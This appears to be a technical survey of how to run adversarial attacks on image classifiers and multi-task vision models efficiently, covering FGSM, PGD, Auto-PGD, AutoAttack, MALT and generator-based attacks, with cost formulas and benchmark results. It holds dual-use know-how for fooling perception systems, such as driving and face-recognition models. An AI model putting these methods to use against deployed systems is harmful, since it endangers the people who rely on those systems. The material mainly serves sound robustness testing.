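# Running adversarial attacks efficiently across many models or tasks at once

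## What it means to attack many models or tasks, and how the cost is counted

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. In the usual example, the attacker shifts a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had recognised the picture now misclassifies it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, traces the idea to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, groups around Szegedy and Biggio independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks from a model's gradients.

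Most attack methods target one model doing one task. People who test robustness often have several models or tasks to attack, such as a set of classifiers to compare or a vision system with separate networks for recognising objects and judging distance. They can always repeat the attack for each model. Whether they can attack them more efficiently depends on what the attacks share, and the literature uses similar words for quite different kinds of sharing.

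### One input, one model

Some notation first. Let x be the input, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ₚ measures its size, and ε is the budget, the largest size the tester allows. The most common measure (p = ∞) is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, sets ε at 16/255, so no pixel value on the usual 0 to 255 scale may change by more than 16.

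To solve the problem, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. A forward pass through the network computes the output and the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient by working back through the layers from the loss to the pixels. The attacker then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss and trims the result to fit the budget. FGSM does this once, and PGD repeats it many times. This report measures compute in gradient evaluations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass of one model on one input.

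The victim model is the one an attack is meant to fool. An attacker who can compute the victim's gradients has white-box access, and one who can at most see its outputs has black-box access. NIST also recognises grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST studies it mainly to test systems against the worst case.

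A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one wrong output chosen beforehand, called the target. A per-input perturbation is made for one particular input, while a universal perturbation is a single pattern meant to work when added to almost any input.

A perturbation computed for one model, task or dataset may also succeed on another. Attackers rely on this effect, called transfer, when they compute a perturbation on a surrogate model they can inspect and then use it on a black-box victim. Transfer can be very uneven. In the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, a plain iterative attack computed on the image classifier ResNet-50 fooled it on 99.6% of images. The same perturbed images fooled VGG-16, an older network of a broadly similar kind, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a different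 architecture, 7.5% of the time.

### Four situations

**Several models doing the same task.** For example, an attacker may be able to inspect five classifiers of different designs that all label the same photographs. Anyone comparing models or attacks is in this position. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 attack implementations against a pool of image classifiers, only some of them hardened against attack, because an attack tuned to one model may do poorly on the next. A single product can also combine several models. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages whose models each examine a different aspect of the page image. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using gradients, so a gradient attack on such a system is more useful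 for testing its limits than for showing what criminals do.

**Several models doing different tasks.** A vision system may use one network to classify images, another to assign every pixel to a category (semantic segmentation) and a third to estimate depth. In *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) consider this case and argue that an attacker may want to harm all of a system's components efficiently. Their method computes a different perturbation for each task, so no single image has to fool every model.

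A multi-task model is one model that does several tasks, usually with a shared backbone that turns the input into internal features and a separate head for each task. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines a "multitask attack" as one perturbation that corrupts several of these outputs together. The paper's example is a driving model that both classifies objects and estimates depth. If an attack spoils only one output, the other can still help prevent an accident. Spoiling both is harder because the gradient of the averaged loss is the average of the task gradients, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel.

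Some attacks target models or tasks that the attacker cannot access. In *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024) imagine a face-recognition system at a building entrance that also secretly estimates each visitor's gender and age. The attacker knows the backbone, perhaps because the developer used a public one, and can access the head that identifies people, but has neither the gender-and-age head nor labelled data for that task. When the target is an unseen model, the usual approach is to attack several surrogates at once. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) explains, following earlier work by Liu and others, that an input that fools several models is more likely to fool another. This is a reasonable assumption, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a target very unlike the surrogates.

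### The price of separate attacks

Suppose the tester attacks every model separately, with a fresh per-input perturbation each time. Let

- N be the number of inputs,
- M the number of models,
- T the number of steps in each attack,
- R the number of restarts, meaning complete runs from different starting points, in case one run gets stuck.

The total number of gradient evaluations is then N·M·T·R. With 1,000 images, 5 models, 100 steps and one run per image-model pair (R = 1), that is 500,000.

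A hundred steps is at the upper end of normal practice. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) gives 20, 50 or 100 steps as typical for robustness tests, and puts the compute at roughly 40 to 200 times that of an ordinary prediction. The factor of 200 comes from a hundred steps with two passes each, assuming a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward one. Running the five models normally on the thousand images takes 5,000 forward passes, while attacking them takes about a million forward and backward passes. The number of steps depends heavily on the aim of the attack. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues uses 10 steps for non-targeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, which would change the total from 500,000 steps to 50,000 or 1.5 million.

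The formula is crude, partly because it treats all gradient evaluations as equal, although a large network needs more compute per pass than a small one. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses a similar product for a single model, multiplying the numbers of steps, restarts and samples by K, the compute needed for one backward pass. For the proposed defence, K was 5.4 times that of the models used for comparison, so 800 passes against the defence took about as much compute as 4,320 against the comparison models. When the M models differ in size, the tester should add up the compute each one needs instead of multiplying by M.

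Step counts are also a poor way to compare attacks. Cinà and colleagues note that some attacks make one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while others include restarts or an internal search for good settings in what they report as one iteration. Their benchmark therefore wraps each model in a counter that records every forward and backward pass, and it stops any attack that exceeds a fixed limit. With each pass counted as one query, the running example takes a million queries. Many attacks use fewer queries than the formula gives because they stop working on an image once they have fooled the model.

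Finally, the formula leaves out work done in advance. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of attacks on agents that learn by trial and error, counts preparation and execution separately because some attackers train a network at length beforehand and then need only a forward pass for each perturbation. Generators, which are networks trained to output perturbations for images, also shift computation from execution to preparation.

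### Sharing a perturbation, sharing a computation

Now suppose the tester wants one perturbation per image that fools all five classifiers. The natural method is gradient ascent on the sum of the five losses. The gradient of that sum is the sum of five gradients, each of which requires a forward and backward pass through a different network. Each step on each image therefore takes five gradient evaluations, so a hundred steps on a thousand images take 500,000, the same as before.

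So the shared perturbation saves no gradient evaluations. The tester finishes with 1,000 perturbations instead of 5,000, and each is a compromise between five models. The advantage is that a single altered image may fool all five models, and perhaps one that was not in the set. Computing a universal perturbation on the same thousand images, with a hundred sweeps through all the images and all five models, also takes 500,000 gradient evaluations, but the result can then be applied to any number of new images without further gradient evaluations.

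Attacking several models takes less computation when they share a network. Suppose one multi-task model with five heads replaces the five classifiers. A single forward pass runs the backbone once and feeds all the heads. In the backward pass, the gradients from the heads add up where they reach the backbone, which carries the sum back to the pixels in one pass. The thousand images now take 100,000 gradient evaluations, each requiring somewhat more computation than on a single-task network because of the extra heads. If the backbone accounts for 90% of the computation in a single-task network (an invented but plausible figure), each evaluation takes 1.4 times as much, and the total is equivalent to 140,000 single-task evaluations.

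The saving shrinks if the attacker needs each task's gradient separately, perhaps to stop one task from dominating the others. This takes five separate backward passes through the backbone, which raises the total to about 320,000 on the same assumptions. Nearly all of the saving disappears if the attacker wants a different perturbation for each task, because the five altered images differ after the first step and the backbone has to process each of them.

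| What the tester computes, for 1,000 images and 100 steps | Perturbations produced | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate perturbation for each image and each of 5 models | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| One perturbation per image for all 5 models | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| One universal perturbation for all images and all 5 models | 1 | 500,000 |
| One perturbation per image for a multi-task model with 5 heads | 1,000 | 100,000, each somewhat dearer |
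| A separate perturbation for each image and each head of that model | 5,000 | 500,000 |

Guo and colleagues share computation on the attacker's side. Their generator has one encoder for all tasks and a separate decoder for each, so when the tasks take the same image, the encoder runs once instead of once per task. Each task still gets its own perturbation. Hou and colleagues save computation even when attacking a single model. The network's internal values change little from one step of the attack to the next, so their attack reuses old values wherever the change is small.

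### What a success rate hides

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of inputs for which it finds a perturbation within the budget that makes the model wrong. Cinà and colleagues count inputs that the model already gets wrong as successes with a perturbation of size zero, so a classifier with 90% accuracy on unperturbed inputs has a success rate of 10% before any attack is run. Other papers leave such inputs out, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

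Many papers that attack several victims report the average success rate, which can be badly misleading for a shared perturbation. The quantity of interest is often the joint success rate, the share of inputs on which one perturbation fools every victim at once, and the average does not determine it. Suppose an attack fools each of four models on 80% of inputs. If it fails on the same 20% for every model, the joint rate is 80%. If it fails on a different 20% for each model, with no overlap, the joint rate is 20%. If the failures are independent, it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In general, the joint rate for M models is at most the lowest individual rate and at least the sum of the individual rates minus (M − 1), or zero if that is negative. With a fifth model at 80%, the lower bound is zero.

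In real results too, the success rates on individual models leave the joint rate uncertain. In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked four classifiers of handwritten digits with one perturbation per image, weighting the four losses equally. The attack fooled the individual models on 98.95%, 99.93%, 58.90% and 64.97% of images, an average of 80.7%. Those rates allow the share of images that fooled all four models to be anywhere between 22.75% and 58.90%, and the measured share was 48.17%. Independent failures would have given about 38%, so the images that failed to fool one of the two more robust models must have tended to fail on the other as well.

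Which figure matters depends on the purpose of the attack. A researcher ranking models by robustness needs each model's own rate, from an attack built for that model alone, rather than a joint rate. Someone testing a system whose components check one another needs the joint rate. If a single failure is enough to do harm, the relevant figure is the share of inputs on which at least one victim fails, which lies between 80% and 100% in the example of four models at 80%. Mao and colleagues note that a single failure can be enough in driving, where an attacker who corrupts only a car's reading of a traffic light's colour may cause an accident even if every other prediction is right.

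## Gradient attacks run separately on each model

Ranking models by robustness takes a separate attack on each one. Most of the attacks in use build on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient evaluation:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry (+1, −1 or 0), so each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. The sizes of the entries can be discarded because the budget limits only the largest change to any pixel, so moving one pixel by ε doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

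An image of three pixels, x = (100, 200, 250), might have a loss gradient of (0.03, −0.002, 0.05). The gradient's signs are (+1, −1, +1), so with a budget of 8, FGSM gives (108, 192, 258). Pixel values stop at 255, so the attacker trims this to (108, 192, 255). If the gradient stayed the same throughout the move, the loss would rise by 8 × 0.03 + 8 × 0.002 + 5 × 0.05, or about 0.51.

### From one step to many

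In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and a long move in the initial direction can end up somewhere worse than a shorter one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss, takes many smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient before each. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, write the update as

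xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

where α is the step size. Clip is the projection: it returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

PGD starts from a random point within the budget. Suppose a random shift of (+6, −3, +2) takes the three-pixel image to (106, 197, 252), where the gradient is (0.02, 0.01, −0.04). With α = 4, the step gives (110, 201, 248). The first pixel must stay between 92 and 108, so the projection lowers it to 108, giving (108, 201, 248). The second and third entries of the gradient have different signs at the random starting point than at the original image. FGSM misses this change because it takes a single step using only the gradient at the original image.

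An older iterative version, I-FGSM, starts at the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T, so it can never exceed the budget. The momentum attack MI-FGSM adds a running total g of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dividing by ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, gives every gradient the same weight when it enters the total, and μ sets how quickly older gradients fade. If the total for a pixel is +0.5 and the new entry is −0.2, then with μ = 1 the total becomes +0.3 and the pixel's value keeps rising. Momentum needs no extra gradient evaluations, and its main benefit is that the perturbations transfer better to other models. Tao and colleagues point out that the step size in both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM depends on T, so a tester who decides to use 20 steps instead of 10 has to start again.

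### Auto-PGD

The tester has to choose PGD's step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss tended to level off early, and all seven runs reached a lower loss than the paper's own method, Auto-PGD.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel across its whole allowed range, and halves the step when progress stalls. It decides whether to do so at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so a long period of exploration comes first and the checks become more frequent later. Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

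- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was not halved there.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point it has found. With a budget of 8, the step size starts at 16 and stays there only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum. The tester chooses only the number of steps.

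Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With the standard cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often the best. However, the best step size varied from model to model, so a tester using PGD would have to try several on each one, and trying three triples the compute.

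Step size is not the only thing that can stall an attack. Cross-entropy depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a classifier gives three labels scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first label is correct. The probability of the correct label is about 98%, and the gradient is usable. Now multiply all the scores by 100. The classifier makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack stands still. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

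DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, max z_i is the highest score among the other labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 with or without the multiplication. The loss becomes positive once the model is wrong.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack, a fixed sequence with no settings to tune. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks fools the model. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) counts the passes each attack needs for an image that resists all of them.

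| Attack, in order | What it adds | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | A fast non-targeted attack | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss | Aims in turn at the 9 highest-scoring wrong labels, and copes with rescaled scores | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for 9 targets | 1,827 | 900 |
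| Square Attack | Random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

Using several attacks matters because each one fails badly on some model. On one defended network in the 2020 tests, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to zero. On another network, FAB fooled the model on none of the images it had classified correctly, and Square Attack did better than all three gradient attacks.

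AutoAttack became a standard test largely because it showed that many published defences were less robust than reported. Croce and Hein ran it with the same settings on 49 models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a PGD variant that needs far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

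It still has that role. RobustBench, the usual public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses it, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as the most reliable test to date. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of quick ways to train robust models, runs it alongside PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps.

### Repeating the attack for every model

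A tester can attack many images in one batch on a graphics processor. The batch can also include several copies of an image, each with a different restart or target label, and the tester can run different models on different processors. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of gradient evaluations. The tester can reuse the images, labels and settings from one model to the next.

Gradients differ from model to model. If a second model has the gradient (−0.01, 0.04, 0.02) at the three-pixel image, FGSM gives (92, 208, 255), which differs from the first model's result in two of the three pixels. In a longer attack, the two models work on different images after the first step, so the passes through one model can't be reused for the other. The whole attack has to run again for each model, which is the assumption behind the formula N·M·T·R.

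| Attack | Passes per image and model | Passes for 1,000 images and 5 models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 10,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40 | 200,000 |
| PGD or Auto-PGD, 100 steps | 200 | 1 million |
| AutoAttack, if every image resists | 9,727 | 48.6 million |

If a forward and a backward pass take about the same time, the last row amounts to about 24 million gradient evaluations. Models with a random component can need more work per step, because the gradient changes from one pass to the next. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every Auto-PGD step for such models.

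Published running times are scattered and come from different hardware. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports that full AutoAttack evaluations on 1,024 images took several hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) reports that AutoAttack takes about 100 times as long as PGD with 20 steps. Based on the pass counts in the table, it would take more than 240 times as long, but those counts assume that no image is fooled partway through.

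### Stopping early and starting cheap

AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so the number of passes it needs depends on how robust the model is. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) recorded the passes for 47 defended models, most of them tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 10,000 test images. The most robust model, with a robust accuracy of 65.88% under AutoAttack, took 51.2 million forward and 12.9 million backward passes, or about 6,400 passes per image. The weakest, whose robust accuracy was 1.35%, took about 540 per image. By Melamed and colleagues' count, the images that resisted every attack would account for practically all the forward passes on the most robust model. Early stopping therefore saves the most computation on weak models, and a tester comparing five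 strong ones should expect something closer to the worst case.

The order of the attacks matters for the same reason. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) reports times for an unusual type of classifier that reads the weights of another network instead of pixels. The first AutoAttack member took about 10 seconds per sample on an RTX 2080, and all four took 427 seconds. If the first attack succeeds on a sample, skipping the other three saves nearly seven minutes. The absolute times are a poor guide to ordinary image classifiers, but the gap between the first member and the full sequence is consistent with the pass counts.

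Many testers leave parts out. *Ensemble everything everywhere* used only the first two attacks and 128 images during development, because these two attacks caused most of the loss in accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images and 40 steps instead of 100. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's, which is a small error for a rough comparison but enough to change the order of models with similar accuracy.

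### Choosing targets and starting points

Attacks can also save computation by choosing better target labels. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong labels with the highest scores, but a label with a high score is not always easy to reach. Suppose label A trails the correct label by 2 points, and the attacker can close the gap at 1 point per unit of perturbation. Label B trails by 3 points, but its gap closes at 3 points per unit. The attacker then needs two units of perturbation to reach A but only one to reach B, even though A has the higher score.

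Melamed and colleagues' MALT attack ranks labels by this ratio, computed once from the gradients at the original image, and then runs Auto-PGD on the best nine. The calculation is exact only for a linear classifier, but Melamed and colleagues argue that networks are close enough to linear over such short distances. MALT takes at most 1,900 passes per image. In their timings, it ran about 5 times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack succeeded on more images early. MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on a few more, so the robust accuracy it measured was at most 0.07 points lower.

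*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* also chooses targets more carefully, and reports results comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the time. The BETA attack in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) ran 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average on top RobustBench models, without making the robustness estimate worse.

Liu and colleagues looked at starting points instead. One common method gives the model's output scores random weights, takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum, and starts the attack from there. On 11 models, the weights that led to successful attacks were unevenly distributed, and the pattern differed between models. Their Adaptive Auto Attack learns a model's pattern during the first restart and uses it to choose later starting points. Before each restart, it also ranks the images by loss and drops those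 with the lowest loss, which are probably the hardest to attack successfully. By the end, it attacks only 3% of the images.

On all 47 models, Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average. It used about a tenth as many forward passes and less than a fifth as many backward passes. The reduction was much smaller on three models whose robustness ordinary PGD greatly overestimated, about 2.7-fold for forward passes and 1.5-fold for backward passes. Directions learned from one model may also weaken the attack on another. When Liu and colleagues reversed the learned directions, the measured accuracy of one model rose from 40.0% to 55.5%.

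### Skipping layers between steps

Spiking-PGD, an attack by Hou and colleagues, reduces the computation within each step. For every layer, it compares the current input with the input at the previous step. If the relative change is below a threshold ρ, the attack reuses the layer's old output. Otherwise, it runs the layer as usual. A reused output has no computational link to the current image, so an ordinary backward pass would return a gradient of zero. Spiking-PGD therefore approximates the gradient by passing the gradient at the reused output back through the layer's weights.

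They measured how much layer computation could be skipped in a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10. In a normally trained network, the input to the 17th of 18 layers changed by 47% at the first measured step and by 10% at the tenth. In a network trained to resist attacks, the changes were 9% and 0.7%. By the middle of that run, a threshold of 0.02 would have skipped 2 of the 18 layers in the normal network and all 18 in the robust one. A threshold that suits one model may therefore skip too few or too many layers in another.

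The experiment compared attacks at equal compute, using ResNet-18 on three image datasets and a graph network on two scientific citation datasets. A full run was 20 steps for images and 200 for graphs. To reduce compute, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD took fewer steps, while Spiking-PGD used a higher ρ. On the image datasets, Spiking-PGD was the strongest attack at every level of compute, and its lead was largest at the lowest level. It also beat PGD on the graph datasets at most levels.

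Hou and colleagues then used the attack for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images and needs fresh attacks throughout. Training with ordinary PGD gave 48.75% robust accuracy. A schedule that ran 44% of the operations gave 47.45%, and one that ran 28% gave 43.66%. In the abstract, they claim comparable performance with 30% of the original compute, but judging by these figures, comparable performance takes closer to half. They also measure compute as the share of full operations executed, not as running time. The backward pass still has to apply the weights of skipped layers, and the attack has to store and compare their inputs, so the time saved could be considerably smaller.

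### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

Any saving in computation can make an attack fail where a better one would have succeeded, leading the tester to overestimate the model's robustness. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PGD with 4 restarts of 25 steps gave two CIFAR-10 models almost identical robust accuracies, 66.75% and 66.72%. Under AutoAttack, the first fell slightly, to 65.88%, and the second fell to 36.45%. A third model kept 52.77% under PGD but only 1.35% under AutoAttack. Checking the PGD setting only on the first model would not have revealed that it was too weak for the other two.

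Too few steps, a poor step size or vanishing gradients can cause this. One model in Croce and Hein's tests classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and only 40.22% under AutoAttack. Almost all the entries of its gradient were zero. When Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

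Some defences make the output jump abruptly as the input changes, so the gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is higher, and taking more steps does not help much. On one such model, with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, the better of the two Auto-PGD versions lowered accuracy to 32.34%, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. An attacker with gradients should not do much worse than one without, so it is a strong sign that the gradients are misleading when a gradient-free attack does much better. Another sign is that PGD works best with a very large step size, because it then behaves more like a random search.

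*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist by Carlini and others. Under the checklist, testers should design attacks for the particular defence, use several different kinds of attack, and verify that the attacks have converged. To check convergence, the tester can plot the loss against the number of steps and rerun a sample of images with more steps and restarts. If the loss is still rising, or the accuracy drops in the rerun, the attack stopped too early. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the attack has converged, since PGD with a poor step size also levels off. The tester has to repeat these checks on each model.

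An attack can overestimate a model's robustness but not underestimate it. If a perturbation fools a model, the model is not robust on that image, however little compute the attack used. A failed attack doesn't show that the model is robust, since another attack might succeed. A tester with many models can therefore use PGD to rule out the weak ones and run the attacks that need more compute only on the rest. Even AutoAttack's figure is only an upper limit on a model's true robustness. AutoAttack gave 18.50% for the model with the abrupt outputs, but the figure dropped to 8.0% when Croce and Hein ran Square Attack for longer, with 10 restarts, on 500 images.

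## Trained generators: one for each task, or one shared by all

A gradient attack optimises each image's pixels from scratch, even if the attacker has already fooled the same model on many others. With a generator, the attacker instead optimises the generator's weights once, on many images, and what it learns carries over to new ones. Each new image then needs only one forward pass.

### How training works

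Write G for the generator and θ for its weights. For a non-targeted attack, the attacker wants to

maximise the average of L(f(x + G(x)), y) over θ, subject to ‖G(x)‖ₚ ≤ ε

where the average runs over the training images. A training step goes as follows:

1. The generator takes an image and outputs a raw perturbation, with one number for each pixel value.
2. The attacker scales the perturbation to fit the budget, adds it to the image and trims any pixel value that has left the valid range.
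3. The victim processes the altered image, and the attacker computes the loss.
4. A backward pass carries the gradient through the victim to the altered image and on into the generator. The attacker updates the generator's weights and leaves the victim's alone, which is why papers call the victim frozen.

Each training image therefore takes one gradient evaluation of the victim, plus a forward and a backward pass of the generator. After training, the attacker needs only the generator, not access to the victim. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) calls this a semi-whitebox attack.

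A perturbation can be kept small by scaling all of it or by trimming each entry separately. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) uses scaling, multiplying the raw output by min(1, ε/‖G(x)‖ₚ). Suppose the budget is 8 and the raw output for three pixels is (20, −5, 10). The largest entry is 20, so the factor is 0.4 and the perturbation becomes (8, −2, 4). Trimming, as PGD does, would give (8, −5, 8). Scaling keeps the proportions, but one extreme pixel shrinks the change to all the others. Training seems to correct this, since the paper's universal patterns under a per-pixel limit used the full budget almost everywhere.

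The alternative is to add a term to the loss that penalizes large perturbations, as *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) does. The penalty doesn't rule out large perturbations, so the attacker may still have to reduce the result.

The same set-up can produce a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that the attacker adds to every image. The generator takes a fixed random pattern as input instead of an image, so it always produces the same output. Other methods compute universal perturbations without a generator.

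### Adversarial transformation networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate generator for each target class. Their loss has two parts:

β · (distance between the altered and original images) + (distance between the victim's output and a desired output)

The desired output changes the victim's original output as little as possible. Suppose the victim gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attacker wants the third class to win. The method replaces the third value with 1.5 times the highest one, which gives (0.7, 0.2, 1.05), and rescales the list to sum to 1, which gives about (0.36, 0.10, 0.54). The other two classes keep their order. Training needs no correct labels, because the desired output is computed from the victim's predictions.

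On handwritten digits, Baluja and Fischer tried three generator designs and three values of β against each of ten targets, for a total of 90 networks. The simplest design succeeded on 69.1% of images at β = 0.010, 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001, but the altered digits looked less like the originals as β fell. The method sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, so these rates are hard to compare with those of attacks that do.

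The ImageNet experiments used 20 generators against one classifier, Inception ResNet v2, with five designs for each of four target classes. Three of the designs redrew the whole image and succeeded on between 56.6% and 92.1% of 1,000 test images. The other two added a perturbation and did worse. With "volcano" as the target, they succeeded on only 0.2% and 0.0% of images, even though Baluja and Fischer had tuned the training settings on that class. They also found that these two designs added nearly the same pattern to every image, which is close to a universal perturbation, although the training didn't require one.

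### AdvGAN and GAP

Xiao and colleagues' AdvGAN adds a third network, a discriminator, which learns to tell altered images from real ones. The generator has to fool both the victim and the discriminator, which pushes it towards realistic images. Its full loss is

L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The first term measures how far the victim's output is from the target. The second is low when the discriminator classifies altered images as real. The third is zero until the size of the perturbation exceeds c, and α and β set the relative weights of the terms.

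On handwritten digits, AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3% of images. The rate fell to 91.1% without the discriminator, and to 86.2% when a simple penalty on perturbation size replaced both extra loss terms. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results with a discriminator than without one. They worked on larger images and scaled the output to a fixed budget, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that a discriminator is optional.

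AdvGAN had modest success against hardened models. It lowered a public robust digit classifier's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD, so both attacks failed on most images. Xiao and colleagues also trained generators against ordinary models and tested the perturbations on hardened versions of the same designs. AdvGAN beat FGSM and a slower optimisation attack in 14 of 15 cases, with success rates between 5.6% and 29.5%.

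Poursaeed and colleagues' method, generative adversarial perturbations (GAP), has no discriminator. For a non-targeted attack, training minimises the negative logarithm of the victim's cross-entropy loss. They tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. With a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, per-input perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 80.8% of images, VGG-19 on 84.1% and Inception-v3 on 98.3%.

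A universal perturbation from GAP did better than the per-input generator on VGG-16, at 83.7%. The per-input generator could have matched it by outputting that same pattern for every image, so its lower score must come from imperfect training.

Targeted attacks succeeded much more often when the perturbation could vary with the input. Across ten randomly chosen target classes, per-input perturbations made Inception-v3 output the target class on 89.1% of images, compared with 52.0% for universal ones.

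GAP also works on semantic segmentation with almost no change. The loss compares two maps of labels instead of two single labels, and the generator keeps the same type of architecture. On street scenes, with a budget of 10, per-input perturbations made the victim assign the attacker's chosen label to 96.3% of pixels, and a universal perturbation reached 92.1%. Earlier attacks on segmentation used procedures designed for that task. Since the same type of generator works for both tasks, the next question is whether one network can attack both together.

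### When training pays for itself

Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN produces 1,000 perturbations in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for the optimisation attack. These times exclude training, which the paper mentions without reporting how long it took.

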